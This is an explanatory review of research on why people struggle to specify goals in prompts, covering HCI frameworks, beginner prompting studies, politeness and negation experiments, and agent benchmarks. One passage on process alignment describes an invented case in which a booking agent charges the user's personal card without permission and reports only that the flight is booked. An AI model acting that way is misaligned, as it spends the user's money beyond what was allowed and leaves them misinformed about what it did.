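# Why people struggle to state goals in prompts, and what structured specifications fix

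## What stating a goal to a language model involves

A language model is a program that produces text or code in response to written input, and a prompt is the text a person gives it to tell it what to do. People write prompts in ordinary language, so they don't have to learn a syntax or search through menus. They ask for letters, summaries and travel plans. Increasingly, they also ask for whole pieces of software from coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and change software with little human intervention. The hard part is including enough of the right information for the output to match what the person wanted. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, studied versions of this problem decades before language models existed.

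*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example request "Write me a TODO app". A person who types this has not said which programming language to use, which devices the app should run on or what features it should have, such as due dates, a list that is saved when the window closes, or sharing between two people. The person also hasn't said how anyone would tell that the app works. Each of these is a possible requirement, meaning a single condition that the output must meet. A hired developer would probably ask about some of them and decide the rest from experience. A model that goes straight to writing the app decides all of them, and the person may discover those decisions only by using the app.

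### Result, method and judgement

Terry and colleagues use "alignment" to mean agreement between a user and a system over a particular task, and they divide it into specification, process and evaluation alignment. The word more often refers to training models to act as people intend.

Specification alignment concerns what result the person wants. The person describes the outcome, checks that the system has interpreted the description as intended, and corrects that interpretation until the match is good enough. Given the request above, a coding assistant might first output a plan for a JavaScript and HTML app in which users can add and delete items. Someone who wanted a phone app would then see the mismatch before any code is written. Terry and colleagues distinguish specification alignment from skill in execution. An image generator that makes photorealistic pictures but leaves out details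 the user asked for has poor specification alignment.

Process alignment concerns how the system should produce the result, such as which software libraries to use, which documents to consult, and whether to run the computation on the user's own machine or elsewhere. A person asking a chatbot for a poem can mostly ignore this, but it is harder to ignore when a system acts on someone's behalf. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) gives an invented but believable example in which a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked. The user has the right flight but has unknowingly paid for it. The missing requirement was about payment, so a fuller description of the flight would not have prevented this.

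Evaluation alignment concerns how the person will judge the output. Terry and colleagues separate verifying that an output meets the goal from understanding it, which is harder. A person can check a picture at a glance, but several hundred lines of code take longer, and someone who cannot read code needs other evidence, such as a trial run in a closed-off test environment. The prompt can help by including acceptance criteria, which are stated conditions for judging finished work right or wrong. For example, "A task I add today must still be there tomorrow" both describes the app and gives the person something to check. In the flight example, Long and Chilton contrast a bare confirmation with a message that includes the price ($350) and a warning that the plane lands half an hour after the user's deadline. With the bare confirmation, the user would have to look for the problem.

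A person doesn't have to settle everything before the system acts. Terry and colleagues think it is often more efficient to let the system act first and then correct the result, provided a wrong attempt has minor consequences. They want agreement in advance when actions are expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo.

### Older accounts of the difficulty

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two "gulfs" that are the usual starting point in human-computer interaction. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goal and the commands that would make the machine carry it out, as when someone wants to move a paragraph but cannot find the command. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and the person's grasp of whether the goal has been met, as when someone presses a button and cannot tell whether anything happened. The paper explains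 the appeal of interfaces in which people drag and connect objects on a screen. It contrasts these with interfaces built like a conversation, where language stands between the person and the thing they want to change. Prompting a language model is a return to this conversational kind of interface.

Researchers differ somewhat on how well the gulfs of execution and evaluation describe the use of language models. Terry and colleagues relate specification to the gulf of execution, evaluation to the gulf of evaluation, and process to both. In their view, the user now describes an outcome instead of choosing an operation. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because the user has no sequence of commands to work out, but may widen the gulf of evaluation, because outputs vary unpredictably. They add a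 "gulf of envisioning" between a person's first intentions and a prompt that would get a good result. The disagreement seems largely about labels, since both groups think the effort has moved from operating the machine to working out and wording what one wants.

Another line of older research concerns people who program without being programmers, such as a physicist writing a simulation. The field calls them end-user programmers, and their goals have nothing to do with producing code. Ko, in *Barriers to Successful End-User Programming*, recounts a study of more than thirty students learning Visual Basic.NET, a programming language, to build simple form-based applications. Students could take any problem they felt unable to overcome to a teaching assistant, who wrote down the problem and what the student had already tried. Six barriers accounted for every case:

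| Barrier | What the student could not do |
|---|---|
| Design | Solve the underlying computational problem, such as sorting |
| Selection | Find existing code that does the job, such as tracking time |
| Use | Operate that code once found, such as starting and stopping a timer |
| Coordination | Get parts of the program to communicate, such as sending data between forms |
| Understanding | Form a guess about why the program behaved as it did |
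| Information | Gather evidence to test the guess |

*Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (2023) suggests that generative AI may force researchers to revisit these barriers. Some of them do seem to shrink. A person who asks for a TODO app doesn't have to find a timer component or learn how to start it. But when the app misbehaves, the person still has to guess why and test the guess, possibly without ever having looked at the code. Ko had watched novices try to diagnose failures in the same way, from only the program's visible output. The remedy was the Whyline, a debugging tool that let them ask why something on the screen had or had not happened and showed them the chain of events behind it. In a user study, it cut debugging time by a factor of eight. An ordinary chat window offers no comparable record of why a prompt produced its output.

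### Four recurring failures

Overgeneralization means concluding from one or two outputs that a prompt works, or that the model cannot do something. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey for ordinary users, points out that the same prompt can yield different responses on different attempts. A single output is therefore only one sample. How much this matters depends on what the prompt is for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) observes that a one-off prompt has succeeded once it yields a satisfactory response, while a developer's prompt has to work across many situations. In the paper's running example, a trip advisor, a rule about mentioning visas applies only to international travel, so a developer who tests the advisor only on domestic trips will see nothing wrong. Giving up after one bad output, however, can hurt one-off users as much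 as developers.

An anthropomorphic instruction relies on the understanding, memory or manners one would expect of a person. For example, a colleague can follow "Do it the way you did last time", but a system that has kept nothing from last time cannot. Yang and colleagues note that developers write short prompts because they expect the model to fill the gaps with common sense, and models often do. However, the writer cannot tell beforehand which gaps the model will fill correctly.

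Omission is the failure most directly about content. Yang and colleagues define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Each needed requirement missing from the prompt is an omission error, while a requirement stated wrongly, ambiguously or inconsistently is a commission error. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of a person who types "Write a toast for Taylor" without mentioning that they have in mind a best friend's retirement party, a speech of about five minutes and a joke somewhere in it. Only essential requirements count, so a person who does not care which programming language the TODO app uses commits no error by leaving it out. Counting the omission errors in a prompt therefore requires knowing what the writer needed.

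Trial-and-error iteration means changing a prompt after each unsatisfying output, without a plan or a fixed set of test cases. Yang and colleagues describe a pattern in which a developer writes a first prompt, notices something wrong, adds an instruction and tries again, and sees only a few of the outputs the prompt can produce. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "clarification spiral" in which a coding agent starts building on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and adds requests, and new misunderstandings appear. Revising a prompt is sensible, but without fixed cases to rerun, the person cannot tell whether the latest change helped or broke something that worked before.

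The failures also reinforce one another. A developer who trusts the model to know what a traveller needs will not think to write down the visa rule, and one good answer about a domestic weekend trip will seem to confirm that the prompt was complete.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what researchers know about beginners comes from watching small numbers of them closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people who were not AI experts try to improve a chatbot. This method can reveal people's reasoning as it happens, including reasons that nobody thought to ask about, but it cannot establish how common a habit is in the wider population. It can also miss problems that participants don't notice. The teaching assistants in Ko's study recorded the problems that students brought to them, so their data left out any problem a student never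 noticed, and omitted requirements very often go unnoticed.

Controlled experiments can isolate one step in stating a goal. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 120 beginning coders at three academic institutions write and edit prompts for code. The problems matched the students' skill level, and software checked whether the resulting code was correct. The students still struggled, so the difficulty of the problems and an inability to spot wrong answers are unlikely explanations. Because researchers supply the goal in such experiments, the results reveal little about how people decide what they want.

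Logs of real conversations have the opposite strengths. They record what large numbers of people typed for their own purposes, without a researcher present, but not what those people meant. A user may stop typing because the answer was perfect or because they gave up. Coverage is also uneven. Wang and colleagues complain that open collections such as WildChat capture general chat, while open records of developers talking to coding agents remain scarce.

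Researchers measure the effect of a missing requirement by leaving it out on purpose. Yang and colleagues assembled 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that each contained only some of them, and checked how often outputs met each requirement when the prompt included it and when it did not. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to agents. It contains seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with the goal, the context or the constraints made ambiguous or removed. In one version, a precise request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. The researchers ran every version three times on each of 20 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Because the task stays the same while the information changes, researchers can attribute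 a drop in performance to the missing information. However, real users may not leave out the same things that the researchers chose to remove.

These benchmarks also differ in how they handle an agent's questions. In AM-Bench, nobody replies. Huang and colleagues estimate the value of asking by substituting the agent's average result on the complete version of the task, which assumes that the user would have answered fully. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a scripted, rule-based simulated user, and *LHAW* (2026) gives agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. ClarEval also instructs the agent to ask when a task is ambiguous, and LHAW warns it that critical information may be missing. Ordinary users seldom add such a warning, since they mostly do not know that they have left anything out.

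Simulated people are also easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 human participants with 31 simulators built on language models, over 165 tasks. The simulators were excessively cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with the humans. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulation overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to 9 percentage points. A small gain measured with simulated users is therefore somewhat suspect.

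Many of the studies with human participants date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now long outdated, while much of the recent work on coding agents uses current models but no human participants. Findings about people probably stay valid longer than findings about models, because a new model doesn't remind people to mention details they forget. The harm from these omissions depends on how well the model guesses what is missing, so a failure rate measured in 2023 is a poor guide to the rate today.

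## How beginners write prompts, observed step by step

The ten participants in the chatbot study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues tried to make a bot that talks people through recipes sound and act like a television chef. The task is a fair test of stating a goal because almost everyone knows roughly how a television chef talks, but very few people have had to turn that idea into instructions.

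The participants used BotDesigner, a tool the researchers built for people who don't program. A designer typed instructions in ordinary English and then chatted with the resulting bot. For each reply, the tool sent the instructions and the conversation so far to text-davinci-002, a 2022 language model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Designers could also test prompts systematically by collecting conversations, marking the replies that had gone wrong, and rerunning those moments with a changed prompt to see which replies got better and which got worse.

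### From first conversation to declared success

Two of the ten participants needed help to start. Once they had started, the participants mostly followed the same sequence. They talked to the bot, playing the person cooking, until it gave a reply that was wrong, dull, or unlike anything a chef would say. They then added or reworded a sentence in the instructions to ask for the missing behaviour, and talked to the bot again to look for it. If the behaviour appeared, they considered the problem solved and moved on to the next one. If it didn't, they tried another wording or dropped the idea.

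No participant held more than one or two conversations before editing the prompt, and none used the systematic testing tool. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this approach opportunistic. It is a reasonable one, because the participant has just seen a bad reply and knows what a better one would look like, and anyone teaching a person would correct the mistake on the spot. But the sentence added to the prompt affects every later conversation, while the evidence for it comes from one reply. For example, a sentence added to make the bot chattier while the user chops onions will also apply when the user reports a pan fire.

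The unused testing tool is the more surprising result, because people usually excuse not testing a prompt by saying that chat windows offer no way to do it, and these participants had one. But they were new to BotDesigner, and a collection of test conversations becomes useful over many revisions. People who had to maintain the same bot for a month might have been more inclined to use the tool.

### The jokes and the "Don't say" instruction

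Participant P2 wanted the bot to be funny. When it didn't tell any jokes, P2 concluded that it "doesn't like to tell jokes".

The missing jokes had several possible explanations besides a dislike of jokes. The request might have been weakly worded, the recipe instructions might have overridden it, or the few replies P2 saw might have been unrepresentative. Each of these suggests something to try next, such as a different wording, a sample joke in the prompt, or a few more conversations, whereas a dislike of jokes does not. P2 overgeneralized from a small number of outputs, and thinking of the bot as a person made the conclusion feel natural. It would have been a good inference about a person, since a friend who passes over two requests for a joke probably doesn't want to tell one and would be annoyed by a third request.

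P4, by contrast, wanted the bot to stop using certain words, so P4 added an instruction that began "Don't say" and named them. This didn't work, even though P4 had noticed a real fault and described it accurately, in a sentence that any human assistant would have understood. P4 could not tell from the output alone whether the model had missed the instruction, given it too little weight, or become more likely to produce the words because they were now in the prompt. Later experiments, described below, can partly distinguish these possibilities.

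### Instructing the bot as one would instruct a person

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues saw the same assumption behind much of what the participants wrote. Participants put "please" in their instructions, as they would in a note to a colleague. They also mixed commands to the bot with commands to the end user, who would be cooking with its help. For example, "Check that the pan is hot" could tell the bot to ask about the pan, or it could be a step for the cook. A human reader would work out from the situation who was being addressed, but the model receives only one block of text.

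Some participants expected the bot to remember earlier conversations. But BotDesigner gave the model only the instructions and the current conversation, so a correction made during one chat did not carry over to the next unless the participant also wrote it into the instructions.

The participants' oddest habit was avoiding examples. Putting a few lines of the desired dialogue into the prompt is one of the most direct ways to show a model what to do, but to them it felt like "cheating". A pupil who copies an answer learns nothing, but the participants were building a recipe bot, which didn't need to work out the answer by itself. They also had a more practical reason for caution, since a bot might repeat its sample line about garlic to someone who is baking a cake.

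Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues explain this by saying that people treat computers as social actors. According to this theory, people apply social rules to machines that show social cues, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In a 1990s experiment, Clifford Nass and colleagues had people use a tutoring program and then rate it. People gave kinder ratings when the same computer collected the ratings than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings.

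Most people have only ever written instructions for other people, so beginners may instead be reusing a familiar form, "please" included, without any social feeling towards the bot. If that were the full explanation, it shouldn't matter how human the machine seems. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reviews two experiments that suggest it does matter. In the first, 25 university students used more polite language with ChatGPT when speaking than when typing, and also rated it as more conscious. In the second, with 1,684 participants, politeness faded faster over a session with an AI than over one with another person, and a human-like avatar slowed the fading. So the social explanation probably holds for politeness, although the social rule is not very strong if it weakens within one session. The explanation fits the mixed commands less well, since their writers seem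 to have lost track of who the reader is.

The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and that the participants were technically literate. The findings probably understate the problem, because people less comfortable with software would be unlikely to test more systematically. The study also used an older model, text-davinci-002, and some of these habits may have caused problems in 2022 only because that model handled them badly. Later tests make it possible to check several of the habits individually.

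### Politeness costs almost nothing

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classed 81.5% of 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026 as blunt, meaning that users wrote terse commands or bare requests without softening language. Another 11.6% were neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. A language model gave each conversation one label, so a single "please" in a long exchange may not have counted. The figures also don't show whether the same people used to be more polite.

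Politeness in prompts became a popular topic after *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that rudeness improved accuracy. Dobariya and Kumar gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions with different opening phrases. Accuracy rose from 80.8% after very polite openings ("Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") to 84.8% after very rude ones ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"), a gap equivalent to two of the 50 questions.

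The effect mostly disappeared when they repeated the test. In a second paper under the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the 50 questions in February 2026, and GPT-4o scored 82.2% after very polite openings and 82.6% after very rude ones. They also gave four inexpensive models 570 questions from 57 subjects, in seven tones. GPT-4o scored between 81.0% and 81.3% in every tone from very polite to very rude. Only the extreme tones lowered scores much, and only for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell from 70.9% with no opening phrase to 60.5% after flattery, and ChatGPT-5-nano fell from 82.4% to 71.2% after a death threat. Those openings also add several irrelevant sentences, so tone may not be the only cause. A plain "please" made no significant difference to either model.

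Two other groups found much the same. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on six subjects, with ten runs for every question. Rudeness lowered accuracy in a few humanities subjects for two of the models, but the effects largely lost significance when the researchers pooled the subjects. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on very difficult science questions, asking each 100 times with either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". The choice of phrase changed accuracy on single questions by as much as 60 percentage points, in either direction, but the differences cancelled out over the whole set.

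That result explains how contradictory advice about manners can survive. One person may see a large, real improvement after adding "please" to a failing prompt, and another may see the same after removing it, but neither learns what will help the next prompt. Offering the model a tip and threatening it are also habits that make sense only with people, and they work no better as general methods. *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) again found big swings on individual questions and no reliable way to predict which ones would benefit.

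Tone may affect how an answer reads more than whether it is correct. Mehta and colleagues collected 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, and scored them on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and conciseness. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%. The best style varied by language, with English prompts doing best when courteous or direct, Hindi prompts when deferential and indirect, and Spanish prompts when assertive. The models were already old by 2026, and a score that combines depth with conciseness leaves a lot of room for judgement.

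Tone also has little effect on price, and the evidence conflicts on whether politeness raises or lowers it. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of about 1,366 tokens for polite prompts and 1,199 for rude ones, with nearly equal accuracy (88.7% and 89.0%). *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports the opposite, with impolite prompts adding about 14 tokens, or $0.000168 per prompt. The difference might matter to a company that sends millions of prompts a day. For a beginner, ordinary politeness is harmless, and the only real drawback is the time spent adjusting the tone when something else is causing the problem.

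### "Don't" still fails, though less often with strong models

P4's problem has held up better. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied instructions of the form "do not use the word X" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each of 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and the instruction forbade exactly that word. Rana first measured how likely the model was to produce the word without the ban, a probability written P₀, and then drew 40,000 answers with the ban in place. The chance of a violation followed the curve

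σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. By this formula, the model breaks the ban about 5% of the time for a word it would almost never have used, and about 45% of the time for a word it was practically certain to use.

This is a problem for anyone in P4's position, because people rarely forbid a phrase until the model has produced it, usually more than once. The phrases they ban are therefore the ones that are hardest to suppress.

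Rana also looked at why the ban fails. One popular explanation is that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it, and this happened in 27% of the failures, though also in 13% of the successes. More often, the ban made the word less likely, but not by enough. For the most likely words, it lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 where it succeeded and only 0.19 where it failed. P4's ban could have failed either way. Rana's test is also harsher than P4's situation in one respect, because the model had to answer in a single word. With "Paris" forbidden, it had no good answer left, whereas a recipe bot can nearly always say something else.

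Larger and newer models still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent open and closed models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37–71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did when "not" was removed (in this example, Madrid).

Negative wording can make an instruction less effective, but it doesn't always. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked for an exact number of words in several ways and measured how often the output complied. Across eleven models, "Answer using exactly N words" succeeded 49.5% of the time, "Do not use more or fewer than N words" 39.0%, and "Avoid using any number of words other than N" 28.9%. But the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" succeeded 50.1% of the time, about as often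 as the plain version. Positive wording could also do badly. In a comparison of nine models, success fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when the researchers kept the wording positive but moved the number to the end of a longer sentence. When the requirement was to output data in a strict format called JSON, the "avoid" version did best, although no version succeeded more than about a fifth of the time.

Some of the trouble models seem to have with "don't" is therefore trouble with roundabout sentences. Five human annotators all agreed that one of the weaker wordings asked for exactly N words, but the models still met that requirement 12.2 percentage points less often than with the plain version. A beginner can therefore reread a prompt and find it clear even though a model is less likely to follow it. The absolute rates probably understate what current models can do, since the researchers capped the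 length of the outputs and ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, so it couldn't count words before answering.

The results for coding agents are closer to everyday use. Developers often keep a file of standing rules that the agent loads when it starts work. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to such files in 86 programming tasks and varied only its wording. The rule required a particular comment in every function the agent wrote or changed. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the agent followed it in every such function.

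| Wording of the rule | claude-opus-5 | claude-sonnet-5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment ..." | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add ..." | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without ..." | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 |

Changing the direct rule to the "never" rule cut compliance from 71.6% to 17.3% with the less capable Claude model, but the difference was not statistically significant with the more capable one. Tsuchida and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in different software from the Claude models, which may explain its low figures. They also used only one sentence for each style, so the results may reflect the particular sentences rather than the styles. Even so, "never do this without that" is a natural way to state a rule, and a developer could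 easily write one, test it with the stronger model and then switch to the cheaper one.

Saying what should happen instead seems to help. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) looks at models that play a user with one strong trait, such as frugality, and how that trait spills over into choices it shouldn't affect. A bare prohibition contained the spillover in 5 of 18 cases, while telling the model which way to lean in those other choices contained it in 14. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for software. Models followed more than 99% of the constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, and markedly fewer of those that went against it. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because the second requires the model to suppress its usual solution. For P4, the equivalent would have been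 to leave the unwanted words out of the prompt and describe how a reply should begin.

### Examples help when they contain something new

Beginners' reluctance to "cheat" by giving examples does less harm than it once did on familiar tasks. Early language models often needed examples in the prompt to identify the kind of task. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches models to follow requests, has removed much of that need. *FewMMBench* (2026), which tests models on combined text and images, found that four or eight examples brought instruction-tuned models only marginal gains and sometimes made them slightly worse, while models without that training improved a great deal. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly found that in mathematics, worked solutions in the prompt helped strong models little or not at all compared with a plain instruction.

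Examples are more useful when they contain information the model could not have guessed. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), models judged from medical records whether a patient would develop dementia. Worked examples showed them which details deserved attention and raised their average score from 0.552 to 0.648, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predictions were still poor, but the models' reasoning also changed. In one model that was examined more closely, 40% of explanations included caveats about the patient's other illnesses when examples were provided, compared with 1% without them.

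Current commercial models benefit in the same way when a task is strange enough. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) had models predict the next item in patterns of fruit words that followed a hidden map. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy once the prompt contained 32 examples. The models might need fewer examples if they could reason step by step, which the researchers had suppressed.

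The television chef falls somewhere between these two kinds of task. A model has been trained on plenty of cookery transcripts and can produce a generic chef without help, but it can't know which chef the designer has in mind, how often that chef jokes or how dry the jokes are. A few sample lines would convey this faster than adjectives, though they might not convey all of it. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models samples of ordinary people's writing and a summary of what to write, and found that the models still struggled to imitate the style.

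### Expecting memory and understanding

Users still run into trouble when they expect a model to remember earlier conversations, though software now hides some of the problem. Many chat products carry notes from one conversation to the next, but users can easily overestimate what those notes contain. Programmers use a standing-rules file as memory, and Tsuchida and colleagues cite a survey of 2,853 open-source projects in which 90.6% had one. If a developer corrects the model in conversation but doesn't copy the correction into the file, it may be gone the next day, as happened in BotDesigner. Even a copied correction may not work, since the best wording in the table above still failed in about a fifth of sessions.

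Mixed commands are harder to judge because the later tests of tone and wording don't cover them. Chat systems now usually separate the designer's standing instructions from the end user's messages, so the model can tell who is speaking. That separation doesn't establish whether "Check that the pan is hot" is something for the bot to ask or for the cook to do.

Blunt requests can leave as much for the reader to work out as polite ones. Shao and colleagues also rated how precisely people described what they wanted in the Claude.ai conversations, where more than four in five users were blunt. The most common score was 2, where 1 meant a vague, high-level goal, and 41% of conversations received the lowest rating for breaking work into parts, meaning the user asked for everything at once. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise trace beginning programmers' failed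 prompts more to missing information than to missing technical vocabulary.

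## Working out what you want

A prompt can lack information because the writer forgot to include it or hasn't yet decided what they want. Someone who has to give a toast at a friend's retirement party knows that it should be well received, but may not have considered whether it should mention the friend's bad golf.

People using older software could put off working out exactly what they wanted. Norman, one of the researchers who described the gulfs of execution and evaluation, split the use of a machine into seven stages. The first is setting a goal, the second is forming an intention (a plan definite enough to act on), and the rest cover carrying out the action and checking the result. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that interface research mostly took the second stage for granted. A Bold button works the same way whatever the writer is trying to achieve. But a prompt consists almost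 entirely of the writer's intentions, so it leaves out anything the writer hasn't decided.

### The gulf of envisioning in one toast

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf of envisioning into three gaps. One of them, the capability gap, is not knowing what the task should be. Someone writing the toast for Taylor by hand works this out along the way, perhaps by noticing that one story needs too much explaining and another is unsuitable in front of Taylor's boss. Someone prompting for the toast has to foresee these choices without doing the writing. The paper compares this to explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one, which is harder than it sounds because making the sandwich reminds people of the steps.

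The instruction gap is a person's uncertainty about how to ask for what they want. Suppose the person has decided on a warm toast with one joke about golf. They could type "make it funny", tell the model to act as Taylor's best friend or as an event emcee, or paste in some notes about golf. A human speechwriter would probably write much the same toast from any of these, but a model might not, and the person has no good way to predict how the results would differ.

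The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect of the output. The model returns a fluent retirement toast for Taylor within seconds, but a user who hasn't planned what they want has nothing to compare it with. They understand the toast but can't tell whether it suits Taylor in particular or would suit any retiree, or whether the model could do better.

People have a sensible reason to skip planning, since a bare request takes no effort and the result may be good enough. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that planning is worthwhile when quality matters, partly because people fixate on early solutions and polish them instead of looking for better ones. They cite an early study of artists drawing still lifes, in which those who spent time handling and rearranging the objects made more original drawings. The study is weaker support for planning than it seems, because the artists were moving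 real objects and looking at the result, which resembles trying out drafts as much as planning a prompt.

The account is mostly theory. Subramonyam and colleagues built it from cognitive science, especially a model of writing as planning, putting plans into words and reviewing the text. They then examined ChatGPT, the art-coding tool Spellburst and the code editor Cursor for features that might narrow each gap, and looked for design patterns across 12 systems. They ran no user experiments, so they can't show how wide any gap is or which one causes the most bad toasts. The gaps are also hard to tell apart in practice, because a dull toast could come from any of them. Even so, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the gaps as a core challenge for designers.

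### Prompting as self-monitoring

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty as one of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. It compares a person writing a prompt to a manager delegating work, who has to know the goal, divide it into tasks for others, and judge the results. For example, an employee emailing a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without thinking about it. To get the same email from a model, the employee may first have to notice that tone is a requirement and then put it into words.

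This would explain why instructing a model feels so different from writing. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study in which writers steered a model through the text they were working on or through explicit instructions. Writers found the instructions much harder, because they had to stop thinking about their argument and think about what to tell the system. Tankelevitch and colleagues also reinterpret the chatbot study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues. In their reading, participants who struggled to start may not have known what they wanted the bot to do, and those who drew firm conclusions from one bad reply were overconfident.

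Like the gulf of envisioning, this framework is built from earlier studies. Tankelevitch and colleagues did not measure anyone's metacognition, and they leave the question of whether more self-aware people control models better to future research. Their email example also concerns a goal the user already has and only needs to notice, although they allow for goals that change during the exchange.

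### Criteria that change during grading

People may also think they know what they want until they have to judge outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who had experience building on language models create automatic checks for a prompt. The prompt was for GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, and participants could see its outputs for 100 tweets. They had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, which suggests criteria, lets the user mark individual outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that best agree with those marks.

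The researchers noticed that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading also changes their criteria, a problem they named criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

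One participant wanted the model to ignore hashtags entirely, so that "#Nike" would produce nothing, while another wanted "Nike" listed without the symbol. Both had a criterion against hashtags and got the same check, which only looked for the symbol. A third participant, who was unsure about the same rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Two participants graded outputs before choosing any criteria. Both found this useful, and one discovered rules that weren't in the prompt, but people who graded first still refined their criteria as they graded more. Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

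Participants may not always have been discovering what they wanted. Relaxing "all" to "most" could equally mean lowering their standards to suit what the model can do, which someone who needed a clean database couldn't accept. The participants also had no real use for the list. The researchers supplied the task, and only one participant changed it, though all of them could. Someone who needed the output would probably start with firmer criteria.

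Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end the drift, because new outputs keep raising new cases. They compare it to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more assignments. Their study can't establish this because it followed nine people for one session each, but *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports drift between two separate waves of ratings of research ideas. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticizes several tools for evaluating outputs because they still require users to state their criteria first.

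### Goals that form during the work

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested more directly whether people can say what they want when asked. They had 25 participants imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and asked each one ten questions about features such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer immediately or first request examples or a technical explanation.

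Nobody answered all ten questions outright. When participants asked for examples, they ended up stating a preference 85% of the time, compared with 75% when they asked for explanations. They got stuck in different places, and gender was the only feature everyone treated the same way. But the study counted any preference a participant typed, so we can't tell whether the preference was firm or whether the participant would have bought that sweater. Some participants may also have already had a view and just wanted to look at pictures.

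*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the neutral first draft and requests "a unique tone". When the model asks which tone, the user doesn't know. The user realises they want something restrained but still revealing only after seeing an emotional draft that feels like too much and a toned-down one that feels too distant.

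The paper turns this into a formal model. Iₜ is the set of requirements the user has formed by turn t of the conversation, and it can only grow or become more specific:

I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

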